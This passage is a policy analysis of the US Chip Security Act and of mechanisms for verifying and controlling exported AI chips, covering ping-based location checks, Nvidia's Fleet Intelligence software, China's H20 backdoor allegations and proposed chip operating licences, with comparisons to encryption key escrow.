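- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
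- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with a US headquarters, or another that the department considers reliable, which keeps continuous and secure control of the chips;
- ping-based location verification that runs in software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

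The department may set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could therefore carry out the act without ever using reply times to check a chip's location. The bill leaves that choice to officials, and both the hopes and the fears about chip tracking depend on it.

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
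| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for covered chips |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Report on whether the mechanisms need enhancing |
| Up to 2 years after each of those assessments | Require the enhanced mechanisms, if it considers them appropriate |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to these timescales. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, enhancements that the first assessment recommends might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, and chip technology will have changed considerably by then. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who can predict an inspection can prepare for it. Rehman would prefer the random or short-notice visits that nuclear inspectors use. The bill sets only maximum times, so officials could move faster, and it does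 not prohibit unpredictable inspections.

The first version of any rule is also limited to techniques that were feasible on the day of enactment. The requirement applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip that is already in a foreign data centre and stays there.

### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

Nvidia has campaigned against putting kill switches and backdoors in chips, and the bill's supporters reply that the bill rules them out. The Center for AI Safety writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, which overstates the June text. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down outside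 an approved area). The same clause covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

Under this wording, Congress would not require kill switches. But the clause does not forbid the Secretary from choosing one, and a neighbouring clause preserves all of the department's other enforcement powers under export-control law. The later assessments must also examine methods for "the prevention of unauthorized use", which fairly describes what a kill switch does. A court might well read the clause as limiting the power to require enhancements, since Congress plainly wanted to reassure buyers. Foreign customers deciding whether to trust a US chip would still be safer if the clause included the words "the Secretary may not".

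The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* criticised an earlier version of the bill, under which officials would have assessed mechanisms that verify a chip's workload or degrade its performance. The June version no longer names these mechanisms, and its supporters can fairly call that a concession.

### CSET's comparison of methods

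CSET's study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, asked which ways of locating exported chips deserve consideration and what they would cost. The researchers set four criteria: a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise lists the five categories of method that they reviewed:

- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections;
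- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation mechanisms, which include satellite positioning, methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and ping-based checks.

Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that video is insecure because an owner can stage the tour or use AI to fake the footage. "Secure" in CSET's list thus seems to mean hard for the chip's owner to cheat. The National Academies' Q2 concerns harm to the owner from the check itself, so a method could pass CSET's test and still do badly on Q2.

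The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to choose between the two remaining methods. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

Every scenario produced the same ranking, but all of them used the same model with different inputs. Their agreement shows that the ranking doesn't depend on those inputs within the ranges tried, but it doesn't show that the model is right about smugglers. The ranking does make intuitive sense, because inspectors have to travel to every site, while a landmark can check another chip at almost no extra cost. The advantage of ping-based checks therefore grows with the number of chips abroad. But counting detected chips per dollar leaves out what else an inspector learns,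 such as who runs the site and whether the company is real.

CSET itself concludes that location verification would help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it also concludes that location verification has significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention. It recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security let companies choose their own method at first and impose a particular one only after a testing period. This is close to the trial that the 1996 encryption committee wanted for key escrow, and the June text would allow it.

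### What the checks would catch

On Q1, effectiveness, a smuggling case in Malaysia is encouraging for ping-based checks. A smuggler showed 2,400 chips to inspectors there and then shipped them to China. The inspectors' one visit showed only where the chips were that day. A landmark server in the region could have pinged the chips the following week, and the replies would have arrived too slowly or not at all.

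A smuggled chip would usually stop responding to location checks, because its new owner can keep it off the outside network. But legally held chips also stop responding when they sit in warehouses, break down, or run in data centres that keep sensitive machines offline, and IAPS notes that delay-based checks show little during shipping and storage. If, for illustration, the scheme covered 2 million chips and 1 percent of them were unresponsive at any time for innocent reasons, officials would have 20,000 false leads to sort from the real ones. Smuggled chips tend to disappear in large batches, which would help officials identify them. The final rule may give companies reasonable time to repair a failed mechanism before they must report it, which would reduce false leads but also help smugglers.

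A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, and every chip there will pass the check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025 that a chip's location means little without its context and that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. The point about context is sound. If location checks make smuggling harder, some buyers will presumably rent instead, and the Commerce Department has had to address remote access with separate rules.

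Well-resourced adversaries might still make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. An attack that takes a skilled team several days per chip would be of little use to a smuggler with 50,000 chips, but a software-only method that works on every chip of a model would defeat the scheme. The June text would require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of circumventing a mechanism at scale, which is probably the most useful number for answering Q1. However, that estimate is part of the assessment due two years after enactment, a year after the first rule takes effect.

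Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that the checks would deter "unknowable". At most, the evidence supports the claim that they would produce leads more cheaply than inspectors alone. That is well short of stopping diversion, but export enforcement already works by detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings, and cheap leads would help with that.

### What an attacker could gain

Location checks do much better than key escrow on Q2. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that the required mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities, as any added code or network connection might. But someone who stole a Clipper unit key could listen to a person's calls, while a thief who copies the key one chip uses to answer location checks can only lie about where that chip is. The lie would harm the government that relied on the answer, but the data and models on the chip would be no more exposed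 than before.

If each chip has its own key, a ping-based scheme meets Carnegie's specificity principle for individual chips, because a stolen key is useful only for that chip. But a failure at either of two central points would matter much more. Whoever controls the maker's certificates could vouch for chips that don't exist, and whoever controls the landmarks could falsify results for a whole region.

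The records are a bigger concern than the ping. The June text allows the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip, and to demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips. A foreign intelligence service that stole this record would learn who uses advanced US chips abroad and where, including allied governments if they buy covered chips. The theft would do less damage than the theft of a central key store, because many large data centres are already publicly known. But it would expose every user listed at once, which the theft of a single chip's key would not.

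A ping-based check covers every exported chip, and almost all of these chips are in lawful hands. The check satisfies the focus principle, which protects people who are not targets, only because it collects so little information. It reveals each chip's approximate region and does not access the data on the chip. A scheme that collected more would need a stronger justification for covering every chip.

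### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By his account, their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this".

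Foster's account is weak evidence on its own. He sponsors the bill, he was describing private conversations, and he said that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. His account also need not conflict with the association's statement, since the association was speaking for many chip companies and one of them may find the work much easier than the rest.

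Nvidia's later actions are better evidence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia put the coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

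Nvidia's announcement largely settles whether a chip company can collect location evidence from a large fleet when the owners cooperate. It gives no evidence about whether the location data would be reliable if an owner wanted to deceive the company. Much of the public argument treats these as one question, but the association could be wrong about collecting the evidence and still be right about its reliability against deception.

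### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia presented its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as an optional service that helps operators save energy and spot failing parts. Catching smugglers was not its main purpose. An agent, a small program on the customer's servers, sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud. In May 2026, Nvidia described a separate attestation service that uses cryptography to check that nobody has altered the GPU's firmware. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system uses server measurements and communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites.

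The coverage is still modest. The 100,000 GPUs amount to a little over a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips diverted to China in 2024 and 2025, and Nvidia has not said what share of its total sales they represent. Voltgrid News reports that attestation works only on the two newest generations of Nvidia's chips, which excludes the older H200. Nvidia has also not said when the requirement will start or what happens to a customer that refuses.

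Fleet Intelligence collects much more data than a location check needs, including power use, utilisation and memory traffic, which can reveal a training run. A customer can reasonably volunteer this data in return for better maintenance. Once the software becomes a condition of buying chips, however, collecting the data is harder to justify under the focus principle, because a timed reply would let the regulator check a chip's location without it. Nvidia could reduce the problem by separating the location function from the rest of the software. Customers may also be able to check what the software sends, since it is available as an open-source project, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

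### Who pays and how much

Published views on cost (Q5) have shifted. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a pure-software scheme would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, roughly the price of a few dozen advanced chips. CSET's "non-trivial" implies a higher cost. Part of the gap may come from which costs each includes. Software and a set of landmarks are cheap, but the government also has to investigate leads, and companies need staff to keep records and explain every chip that doesn't respond.

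Some of that burden will fall on honest buyers. Fleet Intelligence is free, but Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the Commerce Department's remote-access rules. Rudometkin was still willing to adopt the software if it helped those customers get approved. Huizenga's original bill was also based on accepting more checks in return for easier exports. Its findings suggest that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

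That exchange gives chip owners a benefit in return for the added risk, whereas Clipper offered its buyers none. But the June text only calls for the department to recommend ways to make the export rules more flexible for chips with these mechanisms. It also lets the Secretary waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on US competitiveness, but the Secretary must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

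### Auditing a scheme that smugglers try to fool

On Q8, oversight, a decline in effectiveness is unusually hard for auditors to detect, because a chip that successfully fakes its location looks exactly like a chip that is where it should be. CSET would have inspectors follow up leads from a ping-based system. Those visits would show how many alarms were false, but not how many passes were, since inspectors wouldn't visit chips that had passed.

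The remedy is to also inspect a random sample of the sites that pass. If inspectors visited 300 of them and found the chips at every one, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of passing sites were fakes. The June text permits combinations of methods but does not require this one. Adding the random inspections would cost much less than inspecting every site.

Safeguards against misuse are weaker. The Commerce Department would have to report to Congress on how well the mechanisms work, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex. The bill does not provide for an outside auditor of the department's use of the chip records, or for notifying owners when officials consult them. It also adopts section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts decisions under that law from most ordinary court review. Carnegie's auditability principle would require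 a record of each use and eventual notice to the phone's user. A company has a weaker claim to such notice than a person whose phone the police have opened, but a log of who consulted the records would be easy to keep and would help expose a dishonest insider.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Under Nvidia's programme, Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the service that checks on them, so it loses business when it reports a customer.

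## The dispute over alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip

On July 31, 2025, when the Chip Security Act was still a bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed to stay within US export limits so that Nvidia could sell it in China. Opponents of mandatory chip mechanisms cite the episode as a warning that such mechanisms cause US companies to lose sales. However, China was already trying to replace foreign chips, which weakens this evidence. As with location checks, the answers below come from applying the two frameworks' questions to the case, not from published findings.

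### From the tracking proposals to the summons

Washington interrupted H20 sales before Beijing did. The Trump administration halted exports of the chip in April 2025 and reversed itself about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House told the government to explore location verification for advanced chips, as Transformer reported.

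The summons came about two weeks after the administration let H20 sales resume (CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). The regulator, quoted by TRT World, justified it by saying that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features and that US experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It cited three Chinese laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents.

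Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia answered the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

### Evidence and allegation

The regulator's notice did not describe any test of an H20 or any incident involving one. The statement about US lawmakers was true, but a bill about future exports is not evidence that a chip already on sale has a backdoor.

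The claim about tracking has some basis. The H20 belongs to the same generation as Nvidia's H100, and researchers had already demonstrated a delay-based location check on H100s. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the key needed for such checks. But a chip that can sign a reply doesn't report its position by itself. Someone has to connect the machine to a network and run the software that passes on the request, and the owner normally controls both.

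There is much less evidence for the claim about remote shutdown. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a remote off-switch in an H20. Nvidia's denial doesn't prove there isn't one, because a buyer cannot inspect every circuit in a chip, and the chip accepts only firmware signed with Nvidia's key. A Chinese data centre could block most remote commands by refusing updates and keeping its machines offline, but it still couldn't rule out a function hidden in the hardware. A regulator in any country could reasonably ask a foreign supplier for documents about this, whatever other motives it had.

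### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., gave the company's fuller argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in control is a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers so that no one flaw can bring down a system. Governments and companies rushed to fix the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws after researchers found them, and Reber thought it perverse for a government to order a new flaw. Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a hostile shutdown could be dangerous.

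Reber anticipated the comparison with phones, which their owners can locate or wipe remotely. He argued that those features are optional and the owner controls them, while a hardware kill switch would be permanent and beyond the owner's control. He compared the kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

This is a good argument against a secret or permanent off-switch. It hardly applies to a location check, which cannot stop a chip, and the post never discusses delay-based checks. Reber's account of Clipper is also one-sided. He writes that its flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the system, but the flaws researchers found helped users evade wiretaps rather than helping outsiders listen in.

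Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking its chips. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he offered the Fleet Intelligence software as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

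This doesn't contradict Reber's post outright, because Reber endorsed monitoring software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent. But under Nvidia's new requirement, the monitoring will no longer be optional for overseas neoclouds.

### What China bought afterwards

The National (2025) cited media reports that China had blocked H20 imports because of the backdoor investigation. The US government then decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. It began reviewing export applications one by one in January 2026 and later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

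By then China was limiting imports of the chips more tightly than the United States was limiting exports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed people for its figure of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. According to an earlier report in The Information, officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training AI models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

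On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ended October 25 (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Kress gave no reason. The US government had just tightened its export rules and Huang had resigned days earlier, so Beijing's reluctance may not fully explain the halt. When Huang returned, the state-backed Global Times warned readers not to expect looser US restrictions and urged self-reliance in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

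### Distrust or industrial policy

In China, the answer to whether US chips can still sell as secure (Q4) is different for the companies that buy the chips and for the government that decides whether companies may buy them.

Chinese companies do not behave as if they distrust Nvidia hardware. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices come from one unnamed person, and growing demand for AI explains part of the rise. Still, few buyers would pay this much for a server if they expected a foreign government to switch it off.

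The Chinese government's behaviour fits industrial policy better than fear of a backdoor. If officials believed that H200s contained one, they would have little reason to discourage the chips for inference but permit them for training, where companies' most valuable models are exposed. The split is better explained as an effort to protect Chinese chipmakers in the inference market, where their products are good enough. CSET's Feldgoise also thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

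The policy also predates the tracking proposals. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that Beijing had used earlier US export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

These motives are hard to separate completely. Reuters describes Beijing's concern as dependence on US technology, and a remote off-switch would make that dependence more dangerous. But Washington had already shown in April 2025 that it could cut off H20 supplies without such a switch. The tracking proposals seem to have influenced the timing and wording of China's complaint much more than the number of chips China bought.

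The proposals did have a diplomatic downside, which belongs under Q7, on international effects. They gave the regulator a justification in US lawmakers' own words. A year later, when Congress moved to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Carnegie's technology-competition use case also includes the question of whether companies would face contradictory laws, which they might for chips sold legally to China. US officials could require proof of a chip's location as a condition of a licence, while Chinese officials could use the data laws cited in the summons to forbid companies from sending that proof. Site audits would avoid the data transfer, but the Chinese government would have to let the auditors in.

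### How easily buyers can switch

A company loses few sales to distrust if its customers have no alternative supplier. Encryption customers had many. The National Academies report cited a count of 846 encryption products, 545 of them (64 percent) from outside the United States. Many encryption products are software, which a user can download in minutes and a supplier can copy at almost no cost.

AI chips are much harder to replace. CSIS estimates that designing a leading chip costs more than $500 million in one recent manufacturing generation and over $700 million in the next. The designer then needs a factory to make the chip, and as of 2023 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors. TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, has allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, so some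 of the supply counted as Chinese may also have come from TSMC.

China's alternatives to Nvidia's chips are improving, but they were still behind in late 2026. Transformer reported in 2025 that Chinese manufacturers planned to triple their output of AI chips in 2026. Yet Reuters wrote in November 2026 that Chinese chips had still not matched the H200, which Nvidia announced in 2023. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price, or roughly $12,000 each. Not all of these cards may be delivered, but the size of the orders strongly suggests that the companies lack adequate local substitutes.

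Counting encryption products is a crude measure because it gives an obscure app the same weight as an iPhone. Counting chip designers would be no better. For Q4 and Q7, a more useful measure is the share of a country's demand that non-US suppliers could meet within a year or two, calculated separately for training and inference. That share is probably small for training almost everywhere. It is larger for inference in China, though orders for Nvidia's weaker cards suggest it is still well below 100%.

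US chips are hard to replace, which protects US sales now but may not for long. A chip designer spreads its huge fixed costs over every unit it sells, so each large order that moves to Huawei helps pay for Huawei's next chip. An encryption company gains much less from one more download. A chip mandate could therefore cost US companies few sales in its first year but still strengthen a competitor over a decade.

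### Whether verification loses or opens sales

CSIS argues that mandates would drive buyers away. It expects customers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to look for suppliers free of US controls. It compares them with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet partly because of US control through its software. The comparison supports the point about trust, but those countries can buy a European fighter instead, while no European company offers an equally close substitute for Nvidia's best training chips. CSIS also says that the Clipper chip caused US technology companies commercial losses, but gives no figure. Clipper products sold poorly, but buyers could choose other secure phones, so this is weak evidence about AI chips.

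Supporters of location checks expect the opposite effect, because officials could approve more sales if they knew where the chips were. CSIS accepts this argument for voluntary checks and recommends easier access for buyers who agree to verification.

The amounts at stake make this plausible. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the US rules of November 2026 could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to Technopolis News. A worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If verification recovered 1 percent of the $44 billion, the gain would be about 35 times the highest estimate for the servers. However, the new rules also restrict data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, so a company might have to verify its users as well before officials approved more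 sales.

Sales to China cannot settle the disagreement, because both governments ration them. Data from countries where buyers can choose freely would be much more informative:

| Data to collect | Result if mandates drive buyers away | Result if verification opens sales |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for chips that need a location mechanism, compared with similar chips that don't, in the same country | Orders shift to the exempt chips or to non-US suppliers | Orders for the covered chips hold steady or grow |
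| US licence decisions for similar buyers with and without verification | No difference in approvals or waiting times | More approvals and shorter waits for verified buyers |
| Foreign governments' tender documents | Tenders exclude chips that report to a US company or agency | Tenders accept such reporting or say nothing about it |
| Cloud companies' response to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Customers refuse and buy elsewhere | Customers install it and keep ordering |

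Both effects could occur at once, with a government ministry deciding not to buy while a commercial cloud company gets its licence sooner. Nvidia's total revenue would not show either effect. Kress told investors that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect the company's overall revenue from the new rules, so another customer may replace one that leaves.

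## Operating licences and remote off-switches

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but whoever has the chip can keep using it. An operating licence would make the chip stop or slow down once its signed permission ran out. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) proposed such licences for data-centre AI chips. They were still only a proposal in September 2026, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026). The judgements below again come from applying the two frameworks, not from published findings.

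### How a chip checks its licence

A chip with a remote "off-switch" needs regular permission to keep running, and the issuer stops it by withholding the next permission. Engineers call this a deadman's switch. The issuer doesn't send a stop signal, because a smuggler could block it by keeping the machine offline.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that a chip maker could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update:

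1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, along with any details the regulator requires about the owner, the location and the intended use.
2. The regulator signs a small file, the licence. It names one chip, carries its own serial number and states an allowance, measured in ticks of the chip's internal clock.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names the right chip and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
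4. If everything matches, the chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> ticks. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, a typical speed for a large AI chip, that is about a week of continuous running.

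Without a valid licence, Petrie's chip reports the problem and does no computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the think tank RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance, which is practically the same as off for training a large model. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on its processors, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes.

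### Firmware checks and embedded blocks

The main attraction of the firmware version is that it could be developed quickly. Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months, and Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. But the scheme depends on a few checks in one place. An attacker with physical access might tamper with the meter or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie thought such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips. A flaw in the firmware itself would be easier to exploit widely, because owners could keep exploiting it indefinitely by never installing the corrected version.

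Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed a much stronger design for future chips, with thousands of small "security blocks" scattered across each one. Every block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and needs its own licence. The block generates a random number, the issuer signs a licence valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature before it resumes work. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. In the main design, the only key the blocks need is the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer wires permanently into the circuit. That key isn't secret, so an attacker gains nothing by copying it out of the chip.

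Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks need about 400 million. That is only 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The figure excludes the circuits that carry requests and licences to and from the blocks, as well as the work of designing and testing them.

The time needed to develop and deploy hardware off-switches is a bigger obstacle than the chip technology itself. Ansari considers them plausible but says they have no working prototypes. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years for such chips to become widespread.

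Having thousands of blocks protects only against attacks on the chip. Someone who stole the signing key could produce valid licences for all 10,000 blocks as easily as for one, so both versions depend on keeping that key safe.

### The case from theft and diversion

Supporters of operating licences argue mainly that they would curb chip smuggling. If the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case had needed 90-day licences, officials could have refused to renew them after learning the chips were gone, and the chips would have stopped working an average of 45 days later. The same applies to stolen chips. A buyer who expected this would pay much less for a smuggled chip, which would make smuggling less profitable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar case, but it accepts that the aim is to reduce the number of working smuggled chips rather than replace export controls.

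Honest buyers might benefit too. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a government could find and deactivate diverted chips, it would have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries that smugglers route chips through. The November 2026 rules for five countries are restrictions of that kind.

However, a licence does not detect smuggling. In both of Petrie's designs, requests and licences can pass through the owner, even by email in the firmware version. A shell company in Malaysia could apply for licences and forward them to China. The scheme works only if an inspection exposes the company, or if the issuer requires a location check with each renewal. A licence is best seen as a penalty that makes inspections and location checks more useful.

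Licences are less suitable for emergencies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes a kill switch as a way to shut down a harmful process quickly, like the emergency systems at a refinery. If an issuer stopped renewing 90-day licences, half the chips would still be running after 45 days.

### The signing key and an escrowed key

An operating licence and key escrow both depend on an outside party guarding a powerful key, but the two keys do different things.

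| | Escrowed decryption key | Licence-signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The vendor, a third party or a government agency | A regulator, the chip maker or several parties jointly |
| How often they use it | When the police have a court order | For every chip, each time its licence runs out |
| What a thief can do | Read other people's data | Keep any chip running without approval |
| What happens if every copy is lost | The police lose access, and users notice nothing | All chips eventually stop |
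| Whether the holder can revoke it after a theft | Not for data that a thief has already copied | Only on chips whose owners install a new public key, and never if the old one is part of the circuit |

The licence-signing key does better on Q2, security, because it doesn't decrypt anything. If the scheme failed, it would either stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong or let chips run when they should not. A hospital renting computing power would suffer if the chips stopped, but its patients' records would stay private.

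Losing the key is a new danger, because an attacker who destroyed every copy could eventually disable all the chips that depend on it. Petrie would store encrypted backups in several places, which is sensible, but each backup must also be protected from theft.

Revocation is a weak point, as it was for the Clipper chip. If a key is stolen, the issuer could move honest owners to a new one through a firmware update, but smugglers would keep the old firmware, which accepts forged licences. In the embedded design, nobody can replace the key in a finished chip. Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips a different key, so that one stolen key would unlock only one batch.

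Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets a licence, because they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. CNAS would allow either the chip maker or a regulator to issue renewals. A regulator has less commercial reason than a chip maker to approve a bad application, but more political reason to refuse a good one.

### Four million renewals a year

If one million chips run continuously on 90-day licences, each chip needs about four renewals a year, and the issuer handles about 4 million a year, or 11,000 a day. The National Academies committee guessed that each phone vendor would receive thousands to tens of thousands of unlock requests a year. The issuer would thus handle roughly as many renewals in a day as a phone vendor would receive unlock requests in a year.

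A computer can check most renewal applications against a list of approved owners, so renewals need not require giving more employees access to the key. Phone unlocking is different because a person has to read each court order, and the committee feared that more employees would need access. An automated renewal service, however, has to keep the signing key available all the time, and an attacker who broke into the service could obtain licences without copying the key. Even if the service wrongly refused only one renewal in 10,000, about 400 chips a year would stop working.

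An outage would do much more damage. If the expiry dates of 90-day licences were spread evenly and owners could not renew early, a nine-day outage would stop 10 percent of the chips, or 100,000. The effect on training could be proportionally larger, because the chips in a training run depend on one another. A cluster of 20,000 chips with scattered expiry dates would lose about 220 on the first day.

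Longer licences reduce this risk but give smugglers more time:

| Licence length | Renewals a year for one million chips | Chips stopped by a nine-day outage | Average time before a refused chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 million | All | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 12 million | 30 percent | 15 days |
| 90 days | 4 million | 10 percent | 45 days |
| 1 year | 1 million | 2.5 percent | 6 months |

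A grace period would remedy this with only a short delay in stopping refused chips. If chips could run for ten days after their licences expired, the nine-day outage would stop none of them, and a refused chip would run for an average of 55 days instead of 45. A chip could also slow down in stages during the grace period, using controls like those that Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*.

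A grace period does not help a chip that restarts, because in Petrie's embedded design every block's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power. A data centre that had a power cut while the licensing service was down could not restart its chips, even if their licences had months left. Petrie suggests emergency channels such as satellite links, or physically carrying licences on storage devices. Someone would have to test those channels regularly, since each of the 10,000 blocks on every chip needs its own licence.

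Local renewal would solve the restart problem but weaken control over the chips. In the firmware version, a data centre could stockpile licences on site. Petrie lists this as an attack, because the owner could keep running the chips after officials refused further licences. The random numbers in the embedded design largely prevent stockpiling, so local renewal there would require a signing key on site or in the host country. That might be acceptable in an allied country if the key worked only on chips sold there. It would defeat the purpose of licensing where officials expect diversion, because whoever controlled the local key could renew licences for smuggled chips indefinitely.

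### Insiders and joint signing

In Carnegie's insider use case, an official who approves applications could license a smuggler's chips, but would leave a record of the decision. Someone able to use the signing key directly could license any number of chips, or sabotage the licensing service and eventually stop every chip that depends on it.

The usual remedy is to require several parties to sign. The National Academies report describes splitting a decryption key into five shares so that any three can unlock the data, but two stolen shares are useless. Petrie applies the same idea to licences and suggests that, for example, two-thirds of a group of regulators might have to sign each one.

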